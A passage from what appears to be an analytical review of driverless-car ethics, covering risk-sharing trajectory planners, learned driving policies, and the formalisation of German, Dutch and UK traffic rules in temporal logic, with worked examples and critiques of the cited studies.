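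Public opinion is a rival source of values. The Moral Machine, an online experiment, asked people around the world whom a driverless car should spare when it cannot spare everyone. Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, cite it as evidence that ethical preferences, such as favouring younger over older pedestrians and humans over animals, vary widely across cultures. The German rules also put humans before animals but forbid favouring the young. Minimising deaths would give a third result, because a car using Evans's figures would hit the younger of two drivers, who is more likely to survive.

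Asking the public has some merit, since everyone on the road bears the risk and a German panel has no authority over drivers in Brazil. But an old person does not have to accept a rule that spares the young just because most people prefer it. If preferences differ between countries, a car might also change whom it protects when it crosses a border. Survey respondents choose between characters whose ages they know and whose deaths are certain, while a real car has to work with blurred images and probabilities. Li and Okhrin also argue that attention to rare dilemmas can obscure everyday decisions, such as how closely to follow another vehicle.

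The commission's rule seems better than the survey for deciding how to treat personal features. People can accept it without agreeing on whose life is worth more, and it gives carmakers no reason to collect data on the age or health of passers-by. Regulators could still use surveys to predict which rules the public will resist. An engineer can't determine from either source whether a moderate crash should count as 4 or 6.

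### From the least harm to a fair share of risk

Goodall later argued that engineers should treat a car's ethics as risk management, the discipline that governments and companies apply to floods and nuclear reactors. Risk management multiplies severity by probability in the same way, but covers every moment of driving and not just crashes. One of his examples comes from a Google patent. A car is waiting behind a large truck that hides the traffic light. If the car moved into the left lane, it could see the light, but it would have a small chance of hitting a vehicle its sensors had missed. The software weighs the value of the information against that risk.

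Goodall thought this approach would be easy to inspect and adjust, and would always recommend some action, even where rules conflict. It would also avoid taking large risks for a small chance of escaping harm. By contrast, a car that must never hit another vehicle might accelerate for a 1% chance of avoiding a crash, even when braking would make the crash slower and much less harmful.

Goodall objected that a sum ignores who bears the risk. In another Google patent, a car in the middle lane has a truck on its left and a small car on its right, and it moves towards the small car because hitting that would do less damage. Suppose the move lowers the expected harm from the truck by 5 units and raises the expected harm from the small car by 3. The total falls by 2, but over millions of miles the drivers of small cars would, without being asked, have more crashes so that others could have fewer.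 Goodall borrows a list of questions from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, including whether the people exposed to a risk benefit from it, whether they had any say, and whether the decision-maker profits from it.

### How the Munich planner works

Geisslinger and colleagues, at the Technical University of Munich, built a planner that considers how risk is distributed among road users. It calculates the risk that each candidate trajectory poses to every road user, discards the unacceptable trajectories and scores the rest.

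The harm model begins with Δv, the sudden change in a road user's velocity on impact. For road user A in a collision with B:

Δv_A = m_B ÷ (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α)

Here m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle between the two parties' directions of travel. The square root is the speed at which they approach each other, and the fraction makes the change in velocity larger for the lighter party. If a 1.5-tonne car and a 12-tonne bus meet head-on at 15 metres per second each, the car's velocity changes by about 27 metres per second and the bus's by about 3. This difference was missing from the bridge example, where everyone's injuries counted alike.

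A second formula turns the jolt into harm, H, between 0 and 1:

H = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area))

This is an S-shaped curve that stays low for gentle impacts and then climbs towards 1. The researchers fitted its coefficients to US crash records, so that H is the probability of a serious injury. The term c_area depends on which part of the vehicle takes the impact. The model uses one curve for people inside a vehicle and another for pedestrians and cyclists. It leaves out age, gender, quality of life and property damage.

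Risk is H multiplied by the probability of a collision. Collision probabilities at successive moments are not independent, so the planner uses the highest risk at any moment on the trajectory rather than a sum. Passing close to a cyclist for an instant can therefore score the same as driving alongside her at that distance for several seconds. The probabilities cover only uncertainty about where others will move, not the chance that the sensors have missed someone.

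The planner then applies a maximum acceptable risk. If overtaking a cyclist would exceed it and staying behind would not, the car stays behind. The car may take a trajectory that breaks the limit or leads to a collision only if every physically possible trajectory does one or the other. It then chooses by risk alone, ignoring comfort and progress. Geisslinger and colleagues do not set the limit. They suggest the safety of today's human drivers as a first indication, but expect the public to demand much greater safety.

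Among acceptable trajectories, the planner adds comfort and progress to this risk cost:

J_risk = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − w_B J_R

Each w is a weight, and each J puts one principle into numbers:

- **Bayes**, J_B, is the average risk across all road users.
- **Equality**, J_E, is the average difference in risk between pairs of road users.
- **Maximin**, J_M, is the worst harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely, raised to a power γ of at least 1.
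- **Responsibility**, J_R, is a discount on the risk of people who helped to create the danger.

One posted copy of the preprint by Geisslinger and colleagues misprints the last term as J_B, which would cancel the first term. Another copy has J_R, which matches their explanation.

### Three ways past a cyclist

The principles can conflict even in a simple case. Suppose a car with one occupant has three ways to pass a cyclist, and nobody is responsible for any danger. The risks in this example are invented and far higher than a real car should accept.

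| Trajectory | Occupant's risk | Cyclist's risk | Worst harm | Bayes | Equality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.010 | 0.030 | 0.75 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| B | 0.022 | 0.024 | 0.60 | 0.023 | 0.002 |
| C | 0.008 | 0.040 | 0.25 | 0.024 | 0.032 |

A has the lowest average risk, so it is best on the Bayes principle. B is best on equality, because the two people's risks are almost the same. C is best on maximin, because its worst possible injury is much milder.

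If the three terms have equal weights and the exponent γ is 1, the totals are 0.790 for A, 0.625 for B and 0.306 for C, so the car takes C. If γ is 10, the totals are 0.096, 0.031 and 0.056, so the car takes B. The exponent matters because the Bayes and equality terms include small probabilities, while the maximin term measures harm alone and can be as large as 1. With γ at 1, the maximin term therefore dominates the total. Raising it to the tenth power reduces a value of 0.25 to about one in a million.

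Equal weights are therefore not neutral, because under either exponent they lead the car to reject A, the trajectory with the lowest total risk. With γ at 10, the car would choose A only if the Bayes weight were at least about 23 times each of the others.

The maximin term is also meant to give priority to the worst-off. But if the worst harm in each case is the cyclist's, it favours C, the trajectory on which she bears the most risk. Her chance of being in a collision is 16% on C and 4% on A and B, but the term depends only on how badly she could be hurt, not on how likely that is.

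The equality term raises an older problem that philosophers call levelling down. Suppose a fourth trajectory matches A except that the occupant's risk is 0.030 instead of 0.010. This triples the occupant's risk and helps nobody. The Bayes term rises from 0.020 to 0.030, but the equality term falls from 0.020 to zero, so with equal weights the new trajectory scores better. The same happens with any number of road users whenever the planner can raise the lowest risk without changing the others or the worst harm. The equality weight must be no more than half the Bayes weight to prevent this.

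According to *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026), the philosophers Kirchmair and Paulo objected in 2023 that the planner takes some ethical principles out of context and that the principles can directly oppose each other. The principles do conflict in the cyclist example, but conflict alone does not invalidate the planner, since the weights exist to resolve it. The planner still lacks a justification for any particular weights.

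### A discount for the blameworthy

The responsibility term is the most contentious part of the planner. Geisslinger and colleagues want road users to behave responsibly, and worry that pedestrians will learn to step in front of driverless cars because the cars always stop. Their planner works out where each road user could legally and physically be at each moment. If a collision would happen outside that area, the planner can treat the road user as responsible and give less weight to part of their risk. It also gives slightly less weight to the risk to drivers of heavy vehicles, however they behave, because they bring more danger to the road, and to the risk to drivers who could run into someone from behind, because they had the means to avoid it.

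The researchers acknowledge that a pedestrian who runs out carelessly differs from one who is running for his life. Children are a more common difficulty. A six-year-old who chases a ball into the road is outside the legal area, but few people would hold her responsible. The planner cannot make an exception for her because, to avoid discrimination, it does not take age into account.

The equations as printed also conflict with Geisslinger and colleagues' claim that the planner will never try to raise a responsible person's risk without some benefit. Each person's responsibility, r, is between 0 and 1. The Bayes term divides the total risk by the number of road users, but the responsibility term does not. With two road users, each person's risk counts for half in the Bayes term, so an r of 0.5 cancels it, and at any higher r the two terms together would reward the car for raising that person's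 risk. With ten road users, this happens at any r above 0.1. Dividing the responsibility term by the number of road users would fix the problem, and is presumably what the researchers intended.

### Results from 2,000 simulated scenarios

Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner, without its responsibility term, in 2,000 simulated scenarios on city streets, country roads and motorways. Some scenarios came from recorded traffic, and others were designed to be dangerous. They compared the ethical version, which weighted its principles equally, with a selfish version that minimised only the car's own risk and a standard version that did not consider risk.

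The comparison covers the 100 highest risks in each group of road users, since most risks were close to zero. Both versions that took risk into account lowered it for everyone compared with the standard planner. The car's own risk was about the same under the ethical version as under the selfish one, but the risk to others, especially pedestrians and cyclists, was significantly lower. Pedestrians and cyclists still faced more risk than car occupants because a collision hurts them more.

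The simulated accidents are less encouraging. The ethical and selfish planners caused similar total harm to other road users, and the clear advantage for pedestrians and cyclists almost disappeared. Geisslinger and colleagues blame inaccuracies in the risk model and the small number of accidents. Both explanations are plausible, but the first matters more than it may seem. The ethical planner chooses trajectories that score well on its own estimate of risk, so it should do well on that estimate. Accidents are a more independent test, even though their harm was calculated with the same formula.

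The test also could not cover responsibility, because the simulated road users followed fixed paths and never reacted to the car. No one yet knows whether the discount would deter people from stepping into the road.

Geisslinger and colleagues leave the weights open and say they should come from a social consensus of all road users. They plan user studies of people's preferences, and they also consider letting countries or even individuals choose different settings. Individual choice is hard to reconcile with consensus, since a buyer who lowered the weight on other people's risk would be making that decision for every cyclist on the route. TUMFTM's *EthicalTrajectoryPlanning* software is publicly available, so anyone can inspect it, change the weights and rerun all the scenarios, which takes about two days on suitable hardware.

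### Learning to share risk

Li and Okhrin kept the Munich harm model and the Bayes, equality and maximin terms, but trained a neural network to drive by trial and error. They rewarded the network for progress, speed and smoothness, and set a separate limit on its total ethical cost. They trained it on 1,300 scenes from Waymo's recorded traffic and tested it on 75 others.

With the strictest cost limit, 0.6, the average risk to other road users was 0.071 for the ethical version of the system, 0.099 for a selfish version and 0.398 for a standard version with neither objective. The ethical version also had a lower risk to itself than the selfish one (0.029 against 0.041). Li and Okhrin conclude that cooperative driving makes the car safer too. The ethical version also had the lower risk to itself at the middle limit, but at the loosest limit the selfish version did (0.025 against 0.031).

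The difference between the ethical and selfish versions is also small compared with the variation between scenes, and it depends on the training method. When the researchers removed the network's memory of past moments, the ethical objective produced more risk to others than the selfish one at all three limits. Giving a learning system a fairer objective therefore does not guarantee that it will drive more fairly.

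Learning does not remove the need to put numbers on harm either. The reward gave 25 points for arriving at the destination. It deducted 10 for hitting another vehicle and 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, the same as for driving off the road. On these figures alone, a car that would otherwise never arrive would accept up to a 62% chance of hitting a pedestrian. The ethical cost limit is meant to prevent this, but the figures are still a severity function.

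### Risk from the other driver's seat

Tolksdorf and colleagues argue that a planner should also account for how a situation looks to others. Suppose a driverless car overtakes through another driver's blind spot and cuts in ahead. The car has measured the gap and planned its manoeuvre, so its own estimate of the risk is low, but the other driver is taken by surprise. The researchers' planner therefore estimates two risks for each pair of vehicles, one from each side, with more uncertainty where the other driver would find the car harder to predict.

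One study compared three planning objectives in 683 simulated scenarios, mostly at T-junctions. The egoistic planner minimised risk from the car's perspective, the altruistic planner minimised it from everyone else's, and the collective planner minimised the average of the two. Compared with the egoistic planner, the collective planner raised the car's risk cost by 7.5% to 8.7% and lowered every other road user's by 8.4% to 22.3%. The altruistic planner had the worst overall result because it put the car at much greater risk without consistently lowering the others' risk much further.

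The collective planner was not always more cautious. In a merging scenario, it accelerated into a narrow gap when other drivers could predict the car well, but slowed down and merged behind them into a larger gap when they were less certain.

These results depend on how uncertain other drivers are about the car. Tolksdorf and colleagues set this uncertainty by hand at three levels because models that could estimate it are still at an early stage. The simulated drivers also did not react to the car, so the study could not show whether predictable driving prevents crashes. The collective objective resembles the Bayes principle in that it adds up the risks on both sides and has no term for how evenly people share them. In principle, it could still put a large risk on one cyclist in exchange for many small reductions in risk elsewhere.

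Tolksdorf and colleagues criticise the Munich planner for treating risk as the same for both parties in a collision. The criticism is fair about uncertainty but not about injury, because the Munich formula assigns the lighter party the larger jolt. Tolksdorf's team used an impact-energy model in their own simulations, and they expect that a more suitable severity model would widen the differences between road users' risks.

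## Writing traffic law in formal logic

Traffic law is the most favourable test of rule-based ethics because lawmakers have already chosen the values and written the rules, whereas no authority has settled how many moderate crashes are as bad as one severe crash. Most traffic rules concern things a car can measure, such as speed, distance and position in a lane, and where the wording is unclear, courts have often ruled on what it means. If engineers cannot turn these rules into code, they are unlikely to do better with a duty such as respect for human life.

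Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues argue in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (2020) that traffic rules are usually imprecise because courts must be able to judge cases with little evidence. A driverless car records the traffic around it, so a court could hold the car to exact numerical limits.

Some other kinds of law are easier to formalise. McLachlan, Neil and colleagues (2021), in *Smart Automotive Technology Adherence to the Law*, contrast the rules for building cars with the rules for driving them. European law sets detailed technical standards for brakes, which an engineer can translate fairly directly. A driver, however, must brake when necessary to prevent a collision and not brake when that might cause one, and judging which applies takes an understanding of the whole situation. Some duties also have no obvious equivalent for a machine. Under the UK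 Highway Code, for example, drivers should use all their mirrors effectively, but a car with rear-facing sensors may not need mirrors.

### Always, eventually and until

Formalisation means rewriting a rule in a language that a computer can evaluate. The building blocks are predicates, which are yes-or-no statements about the scene, such as "the light is red". Ordinary logic joins predicates with "and", "or", "not" and "if … then". Traffic rules also depend on the order of events, so researchers use temporal logic, which adds operators for time:

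- G p ("always") means that p is true at every moment from now on.
- F p ("eventually") means that p is true at some moment from now on.
- p U q ("until") means that p stays true until q becomes true.

A simple red-light rule needs two of them:

G(red ⟹ (¬enter U green))

The arrow means "if … then" and ¬ means "not". At every moment, if the light is red, the car does not enter the junction until the light is green.

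Small errors in translation can change what a rule requires. Manas and colleagues give the example of a rule that a car facing a red light must eventually stop before the intersection. If a programmer wrote only G(red ⟹ F stop), a car could drive through the red light, stop ten minutes later and still comply. The version with "until" has a subtler flaw, because the standard operator requires the light to turn green at some point. If a recording ends while the light is still red, a car that was waiting correctly violates the formula, so an engineer would need a weaker "until" that allows the light to stay red.

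The basic version, linear temporal logic, can express the order of events ("green comes after red") but not durations ("within three seconds"), so *TR2MTL* (2024) treats it as unsuitable for rules with durations. Metric temporal logic attaches time limits to the operators, so F[0,3] p means that p becomes true within three seconds. Signal temporal logic also has time limits and works directly on measured quantities such as speed.

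None of these logics has built-in notions of space. *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules* (Schwammberger and Alves, 2021) discusses a formula for the UK's stop-sign rule that uses "until" twice. The car stays stopped until there is a safe gap, and the gap must last until the car enters. The formula captures the order of events, but "safe gap" remains only a yes-or-no statement. Schwammberger and Alves therefore extended a different logic that can describe which stretches of lane are free.

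### A safe distance in four stages

Maierhofer and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich translated German motorway rules in four stages. Their rule on safe distance shows what each stage involves.

The researchers begin with the legal sources for the duty to keep a safe following distance. The German Road Traffic Regulation requires a driver to keep far enough back to stop safely even if the vehicle in front suddenly slows down or stops. The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, a 1968 treaty on which many countries base their codes, contains a similar duty. For several other rules, the researchers also draw on a legal commentary.

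In the next stage, the researchers made the duty concrete but kept it in ordinary language so that lawyers could check it. The same paragraph of German law restricts sudden braking, so they made that a separate rule. The remaining duty covers every vehicle ahead in the same lane. They also added a provision for cut-ins, which requires the car to restore a safe distance within a set time if another vehicle moves in and makes the gap too small.

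The third stage defines the predicates. Two vehicles are in the same lane if they occupy any lane in common. The other vehicle is in front if its rear bumper is ahead of the car's front bumper. It is cutting in if it straddles two lanes, one of them the car's, and points towards the car's lane. The car keeps a safe distance if the gap between the bumpers is larger than

d = v² ÷ (2a) − v_o² ÷ (2a_o) + v t_d

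Here v is the car's speed, a is its strongest braking and t_d is its reaction time, while v_o and a_o are the other vehicle's speed and strongest braking. The formula subtracts the other vehicle's braking distance from the car's, then adds the distance the car covers before it reacts.

Maierhofer and colleagues set the car's braking at 10 metres per second squared, the braking of the vehicle ahead at 10.5 and the reaction time at 0.3 seconds. If both vehicles are travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), the car covers 9 metres during the reaction time and 45 while braking, and the vehicle ahead covers 42.9 while braking, so the safe distance is about 11 metres. Most of this comes from the reaction time because the two braking distances almost cancel. If the car's speed rises to 36 metres per second and the vehicle ahead stays at 30, the safe distance rises to about 33 metres.

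Eleven metres is very close at that speed. Manas and colleagues mention a German rule of thumb that the gap in metres should be half the speedometer reading, which would be 54 metres. The formula serves the law's stated purpose, since a car that reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes that hard could stop in time. But it would also allow a driverless car to follow so closely that the driver in front might be alarmed.

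The last stage combines the predicates into a formula in metric temporal logic:

```
G( in_same_lane(x_ego, x_o) ∧ in_front_of(x_ego, x_o)
   ∧ ¬O[0,t_c]( cut_in(x_o, x_ego) ∧ P(¬cut_in(x_o, x_ego)) )
   ⟹ keeps_safe_distance_prec(x_ego, x_o) )
```

The symbol x_ego stands for the state of the driverless car, including its position and speed, and x_o for the state of the other vehicle. G and ¬ mean "always" and "not" as before, and ∧ means "and". Two operators refer to the past. P means "at the previous moment", and O[0,t_c] means "at least once in the last t_c seconds", where t_c is the time allowed for restoring the gap, which the researchers set at three seconds.

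The middle line identifies the start of a cut-in, when the other vehicle is cutting in now but was not a moment ago. The full rule requires the car to keep a safe distance from any vehicle ahead in its lane, unless that vehicle started cutting in within the last three seconds.

### When another car cuts in

Suppose the car and its neighbour are both doing 30 metres per second when the neighbour starts to move across, 6 metres ahead. The car needs a gap of 11 metres, so without the middle line of the formula it would break the rule because of another driver's move. The middle line makes the "if" part of the formula false for three seconds, and during that time the car complies whatever the gap.

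After that, the duty applies again. The safe distance shrinks as the car slows, so the car doesn't have to fall back to 11 metres. At 28 metres per second, the safe distance is less than 5 metres. The car can comply by braking at under 1 metre per second squared, which passengers would barely notice.

The formula is looser than the sentence it translates, which requires the car to recover the distance. The formula only tests whether the car has done so once the three seconds are up. A car could spend two seconds accelerating towards the vehicle that cut in without breaking this rule, so another part of the software has to prevent a collision. The definition of a cut-in also leaves a loophole. If the other driver straightens up while still across the line and then continues into the lane, the formula registers a new cut-in and the three seconds start again.

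### Testing the rules on human drivers

Maierhofer and colleagues formalised nine rules and checked eight of them on more than 2,500 vehicles filmed by drone on German motorways. Almost all the vehicles complied with the rules on unnecessary braking (94.9%), impeding traffic (99.8%) and passing on the right (99.2%). Only 77.9% kept to the speed limit and 62.9% kept a safe distance. About 37% obeyed all eight rules. The other three rules had perfect scores, but nobody in the recordings stopped, reversed or blocked an emergency lane. Those scores show that the formulas raise no false alarms, but they don't test whether the formulas would detect a violation.

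Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll formalised six rules for dual carriageways in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020). The rules cover passing on the right, changing lanes safely, overtaking with enough extra speed, keeping a safe distance, not accelerating while someone overtakes, and merging in turn where a lane ends. Each formula has a premise, which states when the rule applies, and a conclusion, which states what the car must do. Exceptions go into the premise. For example, the ban on passing on the right does not apply in dense traffic or in an acceleration lane.

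German law requires a driver who overtakes to go "substantially" faster than the other vehicle. A court had set the minimum difference for trucks at 10 km/h, and Esterle and colleagues used the same figure for cars. They also found an unresolved contradiction in the law. Traffic on the main carriageway has the right of way, but drivers must let others in alternately where a lane ends, and neither rule is written as an exception to the other.

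Esterle and colleagues tested the six German rules on recordings of one German and one Chinese merging area. About 1% of vehicles in the German recording broke the merging rule, compared with more than 2% in the Chinese one. In both places, roughly one lane change in four left too little room for the vehicle behind. Drivers were too close to the vehicle in front about 8% of the time in Germany and 4% in China. The comparison between countries is weak because the two sites had different traffic and the Chinese drivers were not subject to German law. The tests also helped the researchers find mistakes in their predicates. They note that a violation rate near 100% would probably mean the formula was wrong.

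An earlier study, *A Formally Verified Checker of the Safe Distance Traffic Rules* (Rizaldi, Immler and Althoff, 2016), checked 45 minutes of traffic on US Highway 101 and found far better compliance with the duty to keep a safe distance.

| Study | Reaction time | Unit counted | Share keeping a safe distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rizaldi and colleagues | None | 3.9 million data points | 99.7% |
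| Esterle and colleagues, German site | 1 second | Driving time | About 92% |
| Maierhofer and colleagues | 0.3 seconds | Vehicles | 62.9% |

Much of the difference probably comes from how researchers measure compliance. A vehicle that follows too closely for one second out of ten is 90% compliant if they measure time, but a violator if they count vehicles. The assumed reaction time also matters, and Esterle and colleagues use it to explain why they found more violations than the 2016 study.

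### Traffic rules in a proof assistant

Matthias Althoff, one of Maierhofer's co-authors, had earlier worked with other colleagues using Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant. Such a program checks every step of a mathematical proof, which can give more certainty than tests. In *Formalising Traffic Rules for Accountability of Autonomous Vehicles*, Rizaldi and Althoff (2015) encoded five motorway rules from the Vienna Convention, along with an exemption for priority vehicles such as ambulances.

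Some of the five rules lost much of their content when translated into logic. The convention requires drivers to adapt their speed to the road, the weather and other vehicles, but the formal rule covers only posted limits. The convention also allows braking only for safety reasons and requires brake lights. The formal rule covers only the lights, because Rizaldi and Althoff found "safety reasons" too abstract.

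The 2016 study proved that a checker for one of these rules, on safe distance, is correct. The proof had to cover an easily missed case in which two vehicles collide while braking, even though their stopping distances alone suggest that they would stop apart. Suppose a car doing 30 metres per second is 10 metres behind a truck doing 20, and both brake as hard as they can, the car at 8 metres per second squared and the truck at 4. The car hits the truck after about 1.4 seconds because it is still going much faster, although their stopping distances of 56.25 and 50 metres would leave the car 3.75 metres behind the truck. The necessary gap is 12.5 metres. Maierhofer and colleagues' simpler formula avoids this problem by assuming that the vehicle in front can brake harder than the car.

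In *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL* (2017), Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues wrote three formulas for one paragraph on overtaking in the German traffic code and added a reaction time to the safe-distance checker. They distinguished codification, which puts a rule into logic, from concretisation, which defines its terms in metres and seconds, and found concretisation harder.

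One of the three duties is to return to the right-hand lane "as soon as possible" after overtaking. The researchers interpreted this as the moment when the gap to the overtaken vehicle becomes safe, and wrote:

G(merging ⟺ safe-to-return)

The double arrow means that each side is true exactly when the other is. When they checked a manoeuvre from an existing planner, it passed the other two rules but failed this one because the car did not move back at the moment it became safe, which few human drivers would manage either. With a single arrow, the formula only forbids moving back too early, which the car did not do, so the manoeuvre passes. Esterle and colleagues relaxed the same duty in the same way. The weaker formula is much more practical, but it also allows a car to stay in the overtaking lane for the next ten kilometres.

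### How much of the law researchers have covered

| Work | Rules formalised | Main omissions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rizaldi and Althoff | Five Vienna Convention rules and one exemption | Visibility, road friction, reasons for braking |
| Rizaldi and colleagues, on overtaking | Three duties from one paragraph | The rest of the German code |
| Esterle and colleagues | Six dual-carriageway rules | Lane choice, right of way, signs, indicators, pedestrians and cyclists |
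| Maierhofer and colleagues | Nine motorway rules | Junctions and urban roads |
| Schwammberger and Alves | Three UK junction rules | The other 11 junction rules |

Researchers who formalise traffic law often choose motorways because they have no oncoming traffic, pedestrians or crossroads. More recent work also covers urban roads. *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, 2022) covers German junctions with traffic lights, with signs and with neither.

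In an October 2025 survey, Manas and colleagues found that most research still covered only a subset of traffic rules. They call encoding even one jurisdiction's full traffic code "daunting", and the encoded version would need updating whenever the law changed. Rules can also conflict in rare, untested situations, and the number of combinations grows too fast for a computer to check them all.

### Judging, monitoring and steering

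An investigator can use a formal rule to judge a recorded drive, the car can use it to monitor itself on the road, and the planner can use it to choose a trajectory. The rule must meet different requirements for each use.

Judging a recording is easiest because the investigator knows what happened next. For example, one of the nine motorway rules forbids the car to move into the right-hand lane when a vehicle ahead is about to join from a slip road. The formula expresses "about to join" with the operator F, so the rule applies if the vehicle eventually joins. An investigator can check this in the rest of the recording, but a car on the road would have to predict it.

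The safe-distance formula uses only present and past data, so a car can evaluate it while driving. The fastest of the 2016 checkers processed more than 20,000 data points a second on an ordinary processor, so computing speed is not an obstacle either. In *Online legal driving behavior monitoring for self-driving vehicles*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) built a monitor that assesses a car's compliance as it drives, but they regard the law's unclear thresholds as a major obstacle. According to Manas and colleagues, such a monitor can trigger emergency braking or override the planned trajectory. To prevent violations, a monitor has to check the car's plan, though one that checks only past behaviour can still support an investigation.

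Steering a vehicle is the most demanding use of formal traffic rules. Judging a trajectory only requires checking whether it broke the rule, but a planner has to find a better trajectory. As with rulebooks, it therefore needs a measure of how badly each candidate breaks the rule.

### How far a trajectory is from breaking a rule

Signal temporal logic scores a trajectory against a rule with a number called robustness. The number is positive if the trajectory satisfies the rule and negative if it breaks the rule, and its size shows by how much (*Temporal Logic Guided Safe Navigation for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2025).

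For the safe-distance rule, the robustness at one moment is the actual gap minus the required gap. "Always" takes the lowest value over the whole trajectory, and "eventually" takes the highest. Under "always", a trajectory with 8, 5, 1 and 4 metres to spare at four successive moments has a robustness of 1, while one with 3 metres to spare throughout has a robustness of 3. A planner that maximises robustness picks the second although its average margin is smaller, which is sensible for safety because the worst moment matters most.

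But robustness doesn't measure how long a violation lasts. A car that is 2 metres too close scores −2 whether the violation lasts an instant or a minute. The rulebook scores that multiply the size of a violation by its duration would differ between the two cases.

Combining rules brings back the problem of units. The robustness of two rules joined by "and" is the lower of their two values, so a trajectory with 3 metres of spare distance and 2 metres per second of spare speed has a robustness of 2, set by the speed rule. If the engineers measure speed in km/h, the spare speed becomes 7.2 and the robustness becomes 3, set by the distance rule. A planner also needs to stop rewarding robustness beyond some point, or the car will keep dropping back to gain an unnecessary margin.

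Another weakness is that a margin measured at one moment does not show whether it is growing or shrinking. A car half a metre inside its lane has the same margin whether it is drifting towards the line or away from it. *Model Predictive Robustness of Signal Temporal Logic Predicates* (2022) proposes a measure that rises with the probability that the vehicle will satisfy the rule, so the car drifting towards the line would score lower. Robustness can also help a car predict when another driver is likely to break a rule. Manas and colleagues describe a system that Gressenbuch and Althoff trained on robustness values for this purpose.

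Planners are starting to use these formal rules. *SanDRA* (2025), for example, reuses the German safe-distance rule in a system where a large language model makes driving decisions.

### What a proof of compliance establishes

Rizaldi and Althoff originally aimed to settle liability. They argued that nobody could hold a vehicle responsible for a collision if engineers could prove that it always obeys the traffic rules, but the proofs so far establish a narrower claim.

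The 2016 checker provably returns "safe" if and only if two vehicles that brake as the model describes would never collide. Rizaldi and Immler (2020) have published the proof, so anyone can rerun it. The proof rules out mistakes in the algebra, including overlooking the collision with the truck, which is easy to miss. It does not show that any particular car keeps a safe distance, because that depends on the planner, and the checker only evaluates the trajectories it receives.

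The proof also depends on the numbers being right. At 30 metres per second, Maierhofer and colleagues' formula allows a car to follow at 11 metres, assuming it can brake at 10 metres per second squared. If worn tyres limit its braking to 8 and the vehicle ahead brakes at 10.5, the car runs into it at a closing speed of about 29 km/h, even though the mathematics is correct.

Engineers can allow for uncertainty by giving the checker a range for each measurement instead of a single value. With this change, the share of moments that the checker could confirm as safe in the 2016 study fell from 99.7% to 90.9% at the largest margin of error tested. The checker could not rule out a collision in the remaining moments, though they were not necessarily dangerous. A car that responded to every such warning would often brake unnecessarily. All these results depend on the car's sensors having detected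 the other vehicle.

A proof cannot show that a formula means what the law means. Rizaldi and Althoff explain that a car must keep to the rightmost free lane unless it is a priority vehicle or is overtaking, but their formula, as printed, applies the duty whenever the car is not a priority vehicle *or* is not overtaking. An ordinary car is never a priority vehicle, so it would have to keep right even while overtaking. The formula needs "and" in place of "or". This may be only a misprint, but a proof assistant would accept both versions because both are well-formed.

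Lawyers might also miss such an error, because under Maierhofer and colleagues' method they check the ordinary-language sentence rather than the formula. A test on recorded traffic would expose it immediately, since every overtaking car would fail. Proofs and tests on real driving therefore reveal different mistakes, and a rule needs both before anyone relies on it.

A court would still apply the law itself, not the engineers' version of it. It could decide that 11 metres was too close even if the engineers had proved that the car could stop in time. Manas and colleagues make a more modest claim than Rizaldi and Althoff, and it seems about right. They suggest that proving a planner's compliance could reduce a maker's liability, and that formal verification might become part of the evidence that a car is safe.

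## Vague words, exceptions and justified rule-breaking

A court that rejected an 11-metre gap would be deciding what "safe distance" means. The engineers who assumed a reaction time of 0.3 seconds had already made that decision, though they may have thought of the number as a technical setting. Traffic law has many vague terms like this, and most of its rules have exceptions that nobody has fully listed. Human drivers handle both by using judgement on the spot, but engineers have to build that judgement into the software in advance or supply a procedure that can replace it.

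### Open texture

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart considered a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. The rule clearly excludes an ordinary car, but its wording does not settle whether it excludes roller skates or a child's electric car. Hart called this feature of language open texture. He thought careful drafting could not remove it, partly because rule-makers cannot foresee every case and have not decided what they want in the cases they miss. People who banned vehicles to keep a park quiet have not weighed that quiet against a child's enjoyment of a toy car, so whoever applies the rule has to do so.

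An ambiguous phrase has more than one meaning. "Give way to buses and trams leaving a stop", for example, might cover every bus or only those pulling out. A vague phrase has one meaning but no exact limit, as when nobody can say how many metres make "a short distance". A term with open texture can be clear in every case so far and still be unclear in a new one. "Driver" was clear for about a century, but in a car with nobody at the wheel, the driver might be the passenger, the manufacturer or the software.

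An engineer can remove an ambiguity by picking one meaning and a vague boundary by picking a number. Either choice may be wrong, but the engineer can make it before the car goes on the road. Engineers can't remove open texture in advance, because it involves cases nobody has thought of yet.

### Precise and open rules in Dutch law

Dutch traffic law gives an idea of how much of a real code has these problems. Its two main parts are the Road Traffic Act of 1994 and a more detailed set of regulations from 1990. The regulations are mostly concrete because strangers at a junction have a second or two to work out who goes first, so a rule that needed debate would be useless. The code is also short and stable compared with tax or immigration law.

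Some of the regulations are still vague. Drivers may use the hard shoulder only in an emergency, may sound the horn only to avert danger, and must not make unnecessary noise. They must also keep right "as much as possible". A car that followed this literally would scrape along the kerb and pull into every gap between parked vehicles. The phrase means as far right as is reasonable in the traffic, which is sensible but gives a programmer little guidance.

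A yellow light means stop, unless the car is so close that stopping is not reasonably possible. Suppose a car is doing 50 km/h and reacts in half a second. If "reasonably" means braking at 3 metres per second squared, the car needs 39 metres to stop. If it means braking at 6, the car needs 23. A car 30 metres from the line may therefore continue under the first reading but must stop under the second. The right answer might also depend on whether the road is wet or a lorry is close behind.

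Article 5 of the Act is much broader, forbidding any behaviour that causes or could cause danger on the road, or that impedes or could impede traffic. It covers bad driving that no specific rule mentions. It also overrides specific rules when obeying them would create danger or obstruction, because an Act outranks regulations. A programmer who encoded every regulation correctly would still have to make each one conditional on a test as open-ended as "danger".

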